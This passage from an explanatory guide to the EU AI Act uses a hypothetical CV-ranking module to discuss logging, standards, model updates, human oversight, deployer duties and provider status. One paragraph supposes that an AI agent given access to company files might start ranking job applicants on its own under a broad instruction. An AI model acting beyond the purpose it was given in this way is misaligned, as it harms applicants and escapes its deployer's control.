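- the versions of the module and any underlying model, with their instructions and settings, including the shortlist threshold
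- the score, the applicant's position in the ranking and any explanation on the recruiter's screen
- whether the recruiter opened the application, and what the recruiter decided

The second item matters because recruitment software usually starts by extracting structured information from a CV. If the software missed a degree because of an unusual page layout, the mistake would be visible only in the extracted text. The score must also be in the record, because scoring the CV again may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and the model version used in January may no longer be available.

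This list probably goes further than Article 12 strictly requires. CEN's draft European standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, defines traceability under that article as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could pass this check on the system without explaining an individual applicant's score. An employer that expects complaints should ask for more detailed records when it buys the module.

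The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. A log could show that a recruiter never opened an application, which often reveals more than a click on "reject". The draft also bases the retention period on the kind of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept at least until someone can identify and attribute it. Losing a job to another applicant may well be irreversible, and the person affected may take months to suspect the software. Deployers must also keep logs for a minimum period.

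More detailed logs create privacy risks because they can become a second archive of CVs. A vendor can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each CV instead of a copy, but then nobody can reconstruct the recommendation after the employer deletes the CV.

### Which standards will fill in the details?

No standard on transparency or logging gives a presumption of conformity yet. Two European drafts are meant to support Articles 12 and 13, and two international standards provide technical groundwork.

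prEN 18229-1, the logging draft, is the further advanced of the European pair. It went out for public comment, a stage called enquiry, on 28 May 2026. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date, which is about six months before the high-risk duties begin, and the Commission would still have to assess the standard before citing it. Besides defining traceability, the draft covers which events to log for each of the purposes in Article 12, how to store and protect the logs, and what to include about logging in the instructions for use. All of this could still change.

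The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. It describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the recorded information, for use with a risk management system (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence*). Smith (2026, *Two standards, one architecture*) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act, so a vendor will probably need both. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026. The project entry from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*), refers to a 2026 edition but still lists the European version as a final draft.

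prEN 18229-2 is the draft on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes it as containing requirements and guidance for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, but gives no stage or publication date. Its number can cause confusion. An older project entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, assigns the same number to accuracy and robustness. As late as March 2026, Serbia's standards institute listed transparency together with human oversight as Part 3 of the series, in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A vendor that claims to follow "18229-2" should therefore specify the title and date of the draft.

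ISO/IEC 12792 is the only one of the four that has clearly been published (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is also a European standard. Its taxonomy of transparency information defines pieces of information about an AI system and explains their relevance to different groups of people. A vendor could use it to keep terms consistent between the technical file and the instructions for use, but describing an error rate in standard terms does not show that the rate is acceptable.

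### What if the underlying model changes?

The sample figures above apply to one version of the module. Vendors often build such products on a general-purpose language model that another company runs, and that company may change the model. An applicant who would have scored 72 in May might then score 66 in June, even though neither the CV nor the vendor's own software has changed. Punzi and colleagues list model updates, outages and changes in output behaviour among the events that could make scores inconsistent or unfair.

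The vendor can limit the problem by using a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and naming it in the instructions. Before switching to a new version, the vendor can rerun the same 4,000 test applications. It should compare individual results as well as totals, because the new model might leave out the same number of suitable applicants, 220, but different people. An employer should avoid switching during a hiring round, since applicants for the same job would then receive scores from two models.

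Updates that stay within limits the vendor planned for are also much less likely than unplanned ones to count legally as substantial modifications. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The vendor could, for example, specify from the start that it will adopt a new model only if the module still leaves out no more than 25% of suitable applicants and the gap for people with career breaks does not grow. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe such planned changes.

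The supplier of the model has duties too, but they are limited. Under Article 53 and Annex XII of the Act, it must provide documentation about the model, its development and the origin of its data to companies that build on the model. Punzi and colleagues describe this as high-level information. Under Annex XI, only the AI Office and national authorities receive a more detailed account, which covers the training methods and the reasons for key design choices. The supplier may also withhold trade secrets. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models includes a standard documentation form, with entries for intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements, but according to Punzi and colleagues the code largely keeps to the same limits.

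They conclude that vendors may lack the evidence to show that their own systems comply, though they remain legally responsible. This is a serious problem for only some of the evidence. The vendor can measure error rates, compare groups and run ablation tests without knowing how the supplier trained the model, because it only needs to submit CVs and examine the scores. The supplier could not provide these figures anyway unless it had tested the finished recruitment module. The supplier's secrecy is a much bigger problem when the vendor wants to explain a score from the model's internal workings, find the source of a bias or predict what an update will change.

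An open model, which the vendor can download and run itself, makes some of this easier. The vendor controls when the model changes and can apply explanation techniques that need access to its internal workings. But open models are still hard to interpret, and Punzi and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which closed models perform better. The vendor may have to choose between a more capable model and one it can document more fully.

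For closed models, the contract can fill some of the gaps. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of its components, covering the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. A recruitment vendor would want advance notice of updates, continued access to the old version while it tests the new one, and a clear statement of whether the model is suitable for high-risk uses. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but the Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. Such terms could especially help small vendors, which have little bargaining power against the companies that supply the largest models.

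## What must a human overseer be able to do?

A person who oversees a high-risk AI system must be able to understand the system, stay alert to over-reliance on it, interpret its output, decide in any given case not to follow that output, and stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to make this possible. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. But the article does not guarantee that overseers will use these abilities.

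It is also unclear how much oversight is enough. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm commentary from In Principle, finds that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is much less clear about the particular duties of businesses that use AI. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification, and in May 2026 Bollard and colleagues were still expecting separate guidance on compliance. For now, vendors can consult the Act's article on human oversight, a draft European standard and a non-binding Spanish guide.

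### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation for anomalies. Understanding depends largely on the instructions for use. An overseer learns from the sample instructions for the recruitment module, for example, to be careful with applicants who have had long career breaks. Monitoring requires different information. If an update lowers everyone's score by five points, a recruiter working on one vacancy sees only what looks like a weak group of applicants. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares scores across vacancies and weeks, so the provider has to supply figures that allow this comparison.

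Point (b) covers automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named. The Act only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, though some summaries suggest a broader duty. For example, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure.

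The word "remain" suggests something more lasting than a sentence in the manual, such as a reminder after a recruiter has accepted forty recommendations in a row. Either way, the duty is hard to enforce. To prove that a recruiter relied too heavily on a score, an authority would need to know the right decision, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is difficult or impossible to establish in many cases. They also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider controls the design and can add a warning, but research also traces automation bias to motivation and the organisation of work. For example, a recruiter may have only thirty seconds per application, which the provider cannot change.

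Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. The error rates and explanations that Article 13 calls for also help here, but they have to suit the overseer. A chart that is clear to a data scientist may mean nothing to a personnel officer. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, recommends that providers adapt the language to each group of users and show what would have changed the result (counterfactuals). For example, the recruitment module could show that the applicant would have scored 75 instead of 69 with an accounting certificate.

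Point (d) combines four powers. The Act does not define them, but a reasonable reading is:

- **Not using the system:** the recruiter fills a specialised vacancy without the module.
- **Disregarding the output:** the recruiter sees a score of 41 and decides from the CV alone.
- **Overriding the output:** the recruiter moves the applicant onto the shortlist, which replaces the module's own result.
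- **Reversing the output:** the recruiter reopens an application after the rejection has gone out.

The difference between disregarding a score and overriding it matters because later steps may reuse the stored score. If a recruiter ignores an applicant's score of 41 and invites the applicant, but the software carries the 41 into the final ranking, the score still counts against the applicant.

Overseers must have these powers "in any particular situation". A product that lets recruiters override scores above 60 but makes rejections below 60 final would not meet this requirement. A product that requires a 200-word justification for every disagreement and none for agreement is a less clear case. Recruiters can disagree with the system, but doing so takes more work than agreeing, and an authority could reasonably doubt that people can oversee such a system effectively.

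Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That phrase fits physical machinery better than software that ranks applicants. For the recruitment module, a safe state presumably means that applications keep arriving, nobody receives an automatic rejection and recruiters no longer see the suspect scores. AESIA recommends both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan. Without a plan, an employer with 400 applications and one recruiter will be reluctant to stop the system.

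### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure: those the provider builds into the system, when technically feasible, and those it identifies as appropriate for the deployer to carry out. The provider must identify both types before the system goes on the market or into service. "A second recruiter reads thirty low-scoring applications per vacancy" would count as a measure, but "the customer shall ensure appropriate oversight" would not. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversight.

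Vendors have a financial reason to leave as much as possible to their customers, and the Act lets them use "either one or both" types of oversight measure. But an employer cannot add a stop function to a vendor's cloud software or hide scores that the software always displays. Article 14(1) also requires the system's design, including its interface, to permit effective oversight. Providers should therefore be responsible for most controls, and employers for staffing and working time. VDE adds that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. For example, the recruitment module could be built so that it cannot send a rejection until a recruiter has confirmed it.

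The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". If an employer has fifty recruiters, for example, each of them needs to be able to disregard a score, but they do not all need a button that stops the module for the whole company. A vendor might also cite proportionality to justify leaving out an expensive function. That argument is weaker, because the five abilities implement Article 14(1), which requires effective oversight without any such qualification. Proportionality can affect who gets a control and how elaborate it is, but it is unlikely to excuse a system that evaluates people from having the control at all.

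Even a very good interface provides only part of what oversight requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control, which a tired person may lack, and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14's list is mainly about power and knowledge. Self-control and motivation depend heavily on the employer, although Faas and colleagues argue that interface design can help keep people motivated.

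### Is approving each case the same as overseeing the system?

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approval and oversight are different jobs, so a recruiter who approves every interview invitation may not be overseeing the module. They distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is a "gate", and their involvement is constitutive. If the process continues and the person can only block or change the result, the person is a "switch", and their involvement is corrective.

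An accounts module can require a clerk's approval before it holds an invoice, or it can hold invoices automatically and give the clerk a day to object. A well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels. But if the clerk is on holiday, the first arrangement holds no invoices, while the second holds them without review.

Baum and Laux treat oversight as a corrective role. An overseer is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who has to click "approve" for every applicant is instead a component of the process. If that person approves without thinking, nobody is overseeing the system even though a human is involved in every decision.

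The wording of Article 14(4)(d) supports part of this argument. Disregarding, overriding and reversing are all ways to correct a system, and the clause does not require anyone to approve each case. But it does require power over individual outputs, which an analyst who sees only monthly averages does not have. A recruiter who invites an applicant despite a score of 41 uses that power, but also approves every invitation. Baum and Laux's argument allows for this, because they accept that one person may hold both roles. They want employers to keep the roles distinct even then, since running a process makes it harder to judge it with detachment.

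Article 14(5) is harder to reconcile with Baum and Laux's theory. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some public authorities. This requirement is a gate, and the Act includes it among the oversight measures, although the words "in addition" suggest that it supplements ordinary oversight. Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to explain the Act's terms, so lawyers should be careful about reading their definitions into it.

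Points (a) and (e) provide a better legal argument against relying on approvals. They require that somebody be able to monitor the module's operation and stop it, and approving applicants one at a time provides neither ability.

AESIA thinks mandatory approvals provide more protection than Baum and Laux do. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even at high volumes, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to undo. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. AESIA uses "human on the loop" for people who correct a system after it has acted, whereas Baum and Laux also include people who watch in real time and step in before an output takes effect.

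Checking everything can be a poor use of people's time. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, a time pressure that would be familiar to a recruiter with 400 applications. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's typical mistakes and concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they don't establish which method catches the most errors.

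Individual review has value beyond catching errors. Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary chapter on Article 14, accepts that people are not great at double-checking algorithms but thinks they can give those affected a hearing, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). A recruiter who talks to a rejected applicant may learn about relevant experience that was poorly described in the CV and would not appear on any dashboard. Fink also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

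*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers and applies them to a tool that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. A hiring manager judges whether each applicant's score is usable, with help from a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer assesses whether reported problems concern fairness. Both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the scoring tool. While documenting these roles, Gaube and colleagues noticed that it could become unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. The employer should therefore record who has to act on which warning.

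A small firm may have nobody except the recruiter. In that case, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent could review the overall results, even if only periodically, and that the software could show where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### What the draft standards and the Spanish guide add

DIN published prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, on 7 August 2026 for a German public enquiry that closed on 7 October. Older texts, including those by VDE and AESIA, place human oversight in prEN 18229-1, which now covers only logging. Like related drafts, Part 3 is intended mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, according to BSI, the British standards body. The enquiry may have been the last chance to change the text, because the standards bodies can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well.

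The draft costs at least €105.20, but its table of contents is free. The headings show which topics it covers, though not how strict its requirements are. The table below pairs some of the headings with the questions they raise for the recruitment module.

| Topic in the draft | Question for the recruitment module |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long does a recruiter have before a rejection goes out? |
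| Overload and conflict | What happens when one recruiter receives 400 applications? |
| Retrospective review | Who checks past decisions, and can they still change them? |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Which events call for a person, such as an unreadable CV? |
| Continuous monitoring | Who watches the scores while the module is in use? |
| Limits on residual risk in measures left to the deployer | How much risk may the vendor leave to the employer's procedures? |
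| Testing for automation bias | Do recruiters notice when a score is wrong? |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state | Does the product have a working function for each? |

One heading covers testing for automation bias. A requirement to test would go further than Article 14, which on this subject mentions only awareness of the bias. It could also partly meet Laux and Ruschemeier's call for harmonised standards to refer to current research on the bias. The heading does not show whether testing is compulsory or who would be tested. Disregard, override and reverse have separate headings, which suggests that a vendor that wants to follow the standard may need more than a single "ignore" button.

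ISO/IEC 42105, an international project on the same subject, offers guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems for all types of organisation (Serbian standards institute ISS, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. It reached the draft stage in November 2025, and DIN's entry of the same title (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German enquiry. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42105 among the standards that should guide compliance testing. It could help an employer write its procedures, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

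AESIA's guide, which came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together, is more concrete. Its latest revision dates from December 2025, before the Act's amendment, but the wording of Article 14 has not changed since. Its most distinctive suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. For example, a vendor could show recruiters in training a well-qualified applicant with a falsely low score of 38. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because a false score in live use could cause a real mistake. It also wants training to end with an assessment of what people have learned.

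### A screen and workflow for the recruitment module

The following design is one way to apply these ideas, and it probably goes further than Article 14 requires in places. Before a vacancy opens, the analyst who oversees the module checks that the instructions for use cover the type of job and the languages of the applications. If the job is manual work, which the sample instructions exclude, the analyst turns the module off for that vacancy.

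The recruiter first sees an application without its score and records a provisional view: invite, unsure or do not invite. The software then displays the score and can show where it disagrees with the recruiter's view. For one applicant, the screen might read as follows.

> **Application 212 of 400: accounts assistant**
>
> **Your first view:** invite
>
> **Module score:** 69, which is below the shortlist threshold of 70. In the provider's test, recruiters judged 55% of applicants with scores between 68 and 72 suitable for interview.
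>
> **Found in the CV:** four years of bookkeeping (page 1), payroll software (page 2)
>
> **Not found:** accounting certificate
>
> **Warning:** the module could not read part of page 2.
>
> **Known limit:** the module leaves out more suitable applicants who have had a career break of over a year.
>
> **Options:** invite / do not invite / correct the CV text and score again / ask a colleague / hide scores for this vacancy

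The applicant missed the threshold by one point, but the screen shows that a score in this range is little better than chance. Because of the warning, the recruiter also knows to check the unreadable part of page 2, which may contain the missing certificate.

Inviting an applicant should take the same number of clicks as not inviting them, whatever the score. The module records the recruiter's initial view, its own score and the final decision. AESIA likewise recommends recording the system's proposal and the person's final action. If the recruiter invites the applicant, that decision replaces the module's result in all later steps. Rejections go out after five working days, which gives a colleague time to reverse them.

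The option to ask a colleague reflects a finding by Faas and colleagues, whose participants wanted to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. They also wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its results, and to make a meaningful contribution.

The analyst uses a different screen, which compares scores and decisions across vacancies, module versions and groups of applicants. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A page with sixty charts might contain the relevant information, but the analyst could easily miss it. A few alerts would be more useful, for example when the average score falls by more than five points after an update.

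A high rate of agreement between recruiters and the module may mean that recruiters have stopped checking, or that the module is usually right. Decisions on borderline scores are more informative. Only about 55% of applicants around the threshold were suitable in the test, so a recruiter who invites nearly everyone scoring from 70 to 72 is probably following the threshold. The analyst should look at some of those cases before drawing a conclusion, because that vacancy may have had unusually good applicants.

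Any recruiter can hide the scores for their own vacancy and report a problem, but only the analyst can stop the module for the whole company. When the analyst stops it, the software hides existing scores, puts the remaining applications in random order and suspends all unsent rejections. The continuity plan lists the people who will read the applications and the vacancies that can wait.

### What happens to applicants nobody looks at?

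Oversight is hardest to design for applicants who rank low. With the error rates in the sample instructions, a vacancy with 400 applications would produce a shortlist of about 105. Of the other 295, about 22 would be suitable for interview. If the recruiter fills the job from the shortlist and the software then sends 295 rejections, nobody has considered those applicants individually. In Baum and Laux's terms, the recruiter is a gate for people on the shortlist and at most a switch for everyone else.

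Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to read every application. Recruiters cannot disregard a score they never see, although a vendor could argue that being able to scroll down to the last applicant is enough. Article 14 also requires oversight to address foreseeable misuse, such as reading only the shortlist, so the vendor should plan a measure to address this in addition to a warning in the manual.

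Reading all 295 applications would take almost ten hours at two minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a senior post, but for many vacancies it would defeat the purpose of the module. A cheaper procedure is to read three groups:

- applicants just below the threshold, for example with scores from 65 to 69
- applicants whom the module is more likely to misjudge, because it could not read their CV properly or because they have had a long career break
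- a random sample of 30 from everyone below the threshold

The recruiter should read the random sample without scores and mixed with shortlisted applications, so that a low rank does not influence the judgement. The sample mainly checks the module and does not help applicants outside it. At the tested error rate, a sample would contain about two suitable applicants on average, and 9% of samples would contain none, so one vacancy is weak evidence of how well the module works. Over ten similar vacancies, the 300 sampled applicants would include about 22 suitable ones on average. If recruiters found 36, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The recruiters might be more generous than the panel in the provider's test, or the module might have become worse. The analyst should investigate, and could lower the threshold or stop the module in the meantime.

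The software should mark the remaining applications "not reviewed" rather than rejected by a recruiter. Letting the recruiter reject them all with a single click would make human oversight a formality. An accurate record lets the employer find these applicants again if the module proves faulty. Reopening their applications helps only while the job is still vacant, so the random sample has to come before the job offer.

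## What must the business that uses the system do, and whom must it inform?

A business that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check its input data, monitor the results, keep the logs, and stop using the system if it may be putting people at risk. The business must also inform workers and the people it makes decisions about. Most of these duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act and apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The accounts module is not high-risk, so the company using it mainly needs to consider how well its staff understand AI.

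### Preparing to use the system

The first duty in Article 26 is to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An employer therefore has to turn the vendor's manual into working rules. For example, the sample instructions for the recruitment module exclude photographs of CVs, so the employer could set the application form to refuse image files. Just putting the manual on the intranet would be a weak measure, because recruiters could break the instructions without noticing.

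Overseers need competence, training, authority and support. The analyst who monitors the module should be able to read an error rate and know that the module handles career breaks poorly. The analyst should also have the authority to stop the module without asking a manager who has hiring targets. Support includes enough working time and a deputy during holidays. Employers are most likely to neglect authority and support, since it is easier to arrange a training course than to transfer power. The Act leaves employers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum hours, so a regulator would have to show that a particular arrangement was inadequate.

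The employer must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls the data. It writes the job description, though not the CVs. If the description requires a degree that the job does not need, the module will mark down good applicants without one, and the vendor is not to blame. Representativeness matters more if the employer supplies records of its past hires to adjust the ranking.

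Checking for discrimination may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which data-protection law normally restricts. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed deployers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The employer must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. Article 4a does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

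Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database, and may not use a system that its provider should have registered but did not.

### What staff need to know about AI

Article 4 requires the business to support AI literacy for all the AI systems it uses, including the accounts module. This duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the business's behalf. The measures should suit these people's knowledge and experience, the context, and the people the business uses the system on.

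The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the official text of the July amendment, says that lawmakers dropped the stricter duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy because it did not suit every business and burdened smaller ones in particular. For the accounts module, spending an hour showing clerks some wrongly flagged invoices would probably be a reasonable measure. A link to a general video about AI would be harder to defend because it isn't tailored to the context in which the clerks work.

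Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, so an employer cannot use the softer wording of Article 4 to justify appointing an untrained analyst.

### Monitoring, stopping and reporting

The employer must monitor the module following the instructions for use and pass relevant findings to the provider. If there is reason to think that the module may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters use it as instructed, the employer must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act).

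The business must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could be one.

Suppose the analyst finds that the module now leaves out 60% of suitable applicants with a long career break, compared with 36% in the vendor's test, and that most of them are mothers returning to work. This could be indirect sex discrimination. The employer does not need to wait for a court ruling before suspending the module, because it only needs "reason to consider" that there is a risk. A serious incident requires an actual breach and a link to the system, and it is less clear when the same evidence meets that test. Draft guidance covers how to assess the link, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, but it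 deals with the provider's reporting duty rather than the employer's.

An employer that reports such a finding also gives the authority evidence of its own possible discrimination, so it has a reason not to look closely. The Act only partly counters this incentive, because it ties monitoring duties to the provider's instructions, and vague instructions make those duties weak. Providers should specify which comparisons to run and how often.

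The employer must keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. With cloud software, the vendor may hold the logs, so the contract should give the employer access. Six months may be too short for recruitment, because a rejected applicant may bring a claim later, but data-protection law limits how long the employer can keep personal data without a good reason.

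Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They keep the logs with the records that those rules already require.

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

A private employer that buys the recruitment module usually does not have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, from private entities that provide public services, and from deployers that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. A town council that uses the module to hire clerks must therefore carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain need not, however many applicants it screens.

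The assessment has to come before the first use. A bank that scores mortgage applicants would describe:

- the process in which it uses the score, and how often and for how long it will do so
- the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office must develop. The bank may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider, but must update anything that changes. Since the July amendment, it may also refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same material.

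*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases. It is mainly for public authorities, but other organisations can use it too. The supermarket chain might use it voluntarily, because the list of affected groups and likely harms would help its analyst decide what to monitor.

### How does a customer become the provider?

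Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives another AI system a high-risk purpose. These duties include technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment. The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

In the simplest case, a recruitment agency that offers the module to its clients under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the code. A contract can allocate the duties differently, for example by leaving them with the vendor. Putting the employer's logo at the top of an application form probably does not make the employer a provider, because it brands the form rather than the AI system, but the Act does not define the boundary precisely.

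A business that substantially modifies a system can become its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, considers a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original provider did not anticipate or assess them in its initial conformity assessment. The retailer would then become the provider.

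CERRE leaves several smaller changes open. The answer to each depends heavily on the vendor's original assessment:

| Change by the retailer | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Adjusts scoring weights and lowers the shortlist threshold in the vendor's settings | Probably not substantial if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| Retrains the system every year on recent applications | Depends on whether the vendor planned for retraining and for shifts in results between groups |
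| Uses the unchanged system for all jobs, including management | Breaks the instructions; unclear whether it also counts as a modification |

The last case shows a gap in the wording. A substantial modification is "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has not changed the software. The separate rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The retailer may therefore have breached its duty to follow the instructions without becoming the provider, although an authority could argue that a new purpose counts as a change to the system.

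CERRE notes that vendors can choose how broad the initial assessment is. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the vendor but leaves customers more exposed when they change a setting. Before buying, an employer should ask for the permitted range of every setting it expects to use.

### Turning a general assistant into a recruitment tool

A business can become a provider without modifying any software. In another of CERRE's cases, a company connects to a general-purpose AI system and sends it a job description, CVs and a carefully written prompt. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

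CERRE finds the position less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, and companies that sell such assistants have an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. A single recruiter who pastes two CVs into a chat window has hardly changed the purpose of the company's assistant. It is much harder for the company to argue that the purpose is unchanged if the personnel department circulates a standard prompt for comparing all applicants.

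AI agents make this harder because an agent with access to company files might start ranking applicants on its own when given a broad instruction to fill a vacancy. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case because nobody deliberately chose the high-risk purpose. Until there is guidance, a company can reduce the risk by blocking agents' access to the folder that contains applications.

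When a business becomes a provider, the amended Article 25 requires the original supplier to give it sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A business that ignores such a ban could therefore have to fulfil all the provider's duties with almost none of the evidence it needs.

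### Who is responsible when several firms are involved?

Suppose one company supplies the language model, a second builds the recruitment module on it, and a consultancy configures the module for an employer. Responsibilities are usually divided as follows.

| Firm | Usual role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documents the model and agrees in writing on information and assistance for the vendor |
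| Software vendor | Provider of the high-risk system | Ensures that the finished module meets the high-risk requirements |
| Consultancy | Contractor | Keeps the configuration within the vendor's limits, as its contract should require |
| Employer | Deployer | Uses, oversees and monitors the module, and informs the people affected |

The Act does not automatically assign the consultancy a role. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer is the organisation that takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. An organisation does not need technical control to be the deployer, and it remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf. The employer therefore keeps its duties even if it lets the consultancy choose all the settings.

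If the consultancy goes beyond the vendor's limits, either it or the employer could become the provider, because Article 25 applies to deployers and to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. The Act does not specify who "makes" a change that one firm orders and another carries out. The contract should require the vendor's approval for anything outside the documented settings. It can also determine who pays if something goes wrong, but it can't stop an authority from treating either firm as the provider.

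An employer that hands the whole search to a recruitment agency may not be the deployer. In an example from the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a recruitment agency that chooses and runs its own ranking tool is the deployer. An employer that tells the agency which tool to use and what threshold to set may also be a deployer.

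Faults can also arise between systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor makes a planned update to a tool that scores patients' surgical risk. The scores become more accurate, but two other vendors' tools that use them may now work less well. Similarly, if an employer bought its CV reader and its scoring module from different vendors, an update to the reader could change the scores even if the module stayed the same. The employer may be the only one who knows that the two are connected, so it should ask both vendors for notice of updates and rerun some old applications after each one.

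### Informing workers and applicants

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it (Article 26(7)). This would apply if the retailer used its module to evaluate staff for promotion. It could also apply if the analyst's dashboard compares how often each recruiter departs from the scores and managers use the comparison to judge performance, because the recruiters would then be subject to the system as well as using it.

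The Act requires the business to inform workers but not to obtain their consent. National law may go further, because the Act expressly allows rules and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. German works councils, for example, have a say over technical systems that monitor staff.

Article 26(11) protects job applicants from outside the company, who are not its workers. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, "or assist in making decisions", to inform those people that they are subject to the system. The quoted words clearly cover decision support, so the employer has to inform applicants even if a recruiter reads every CV.

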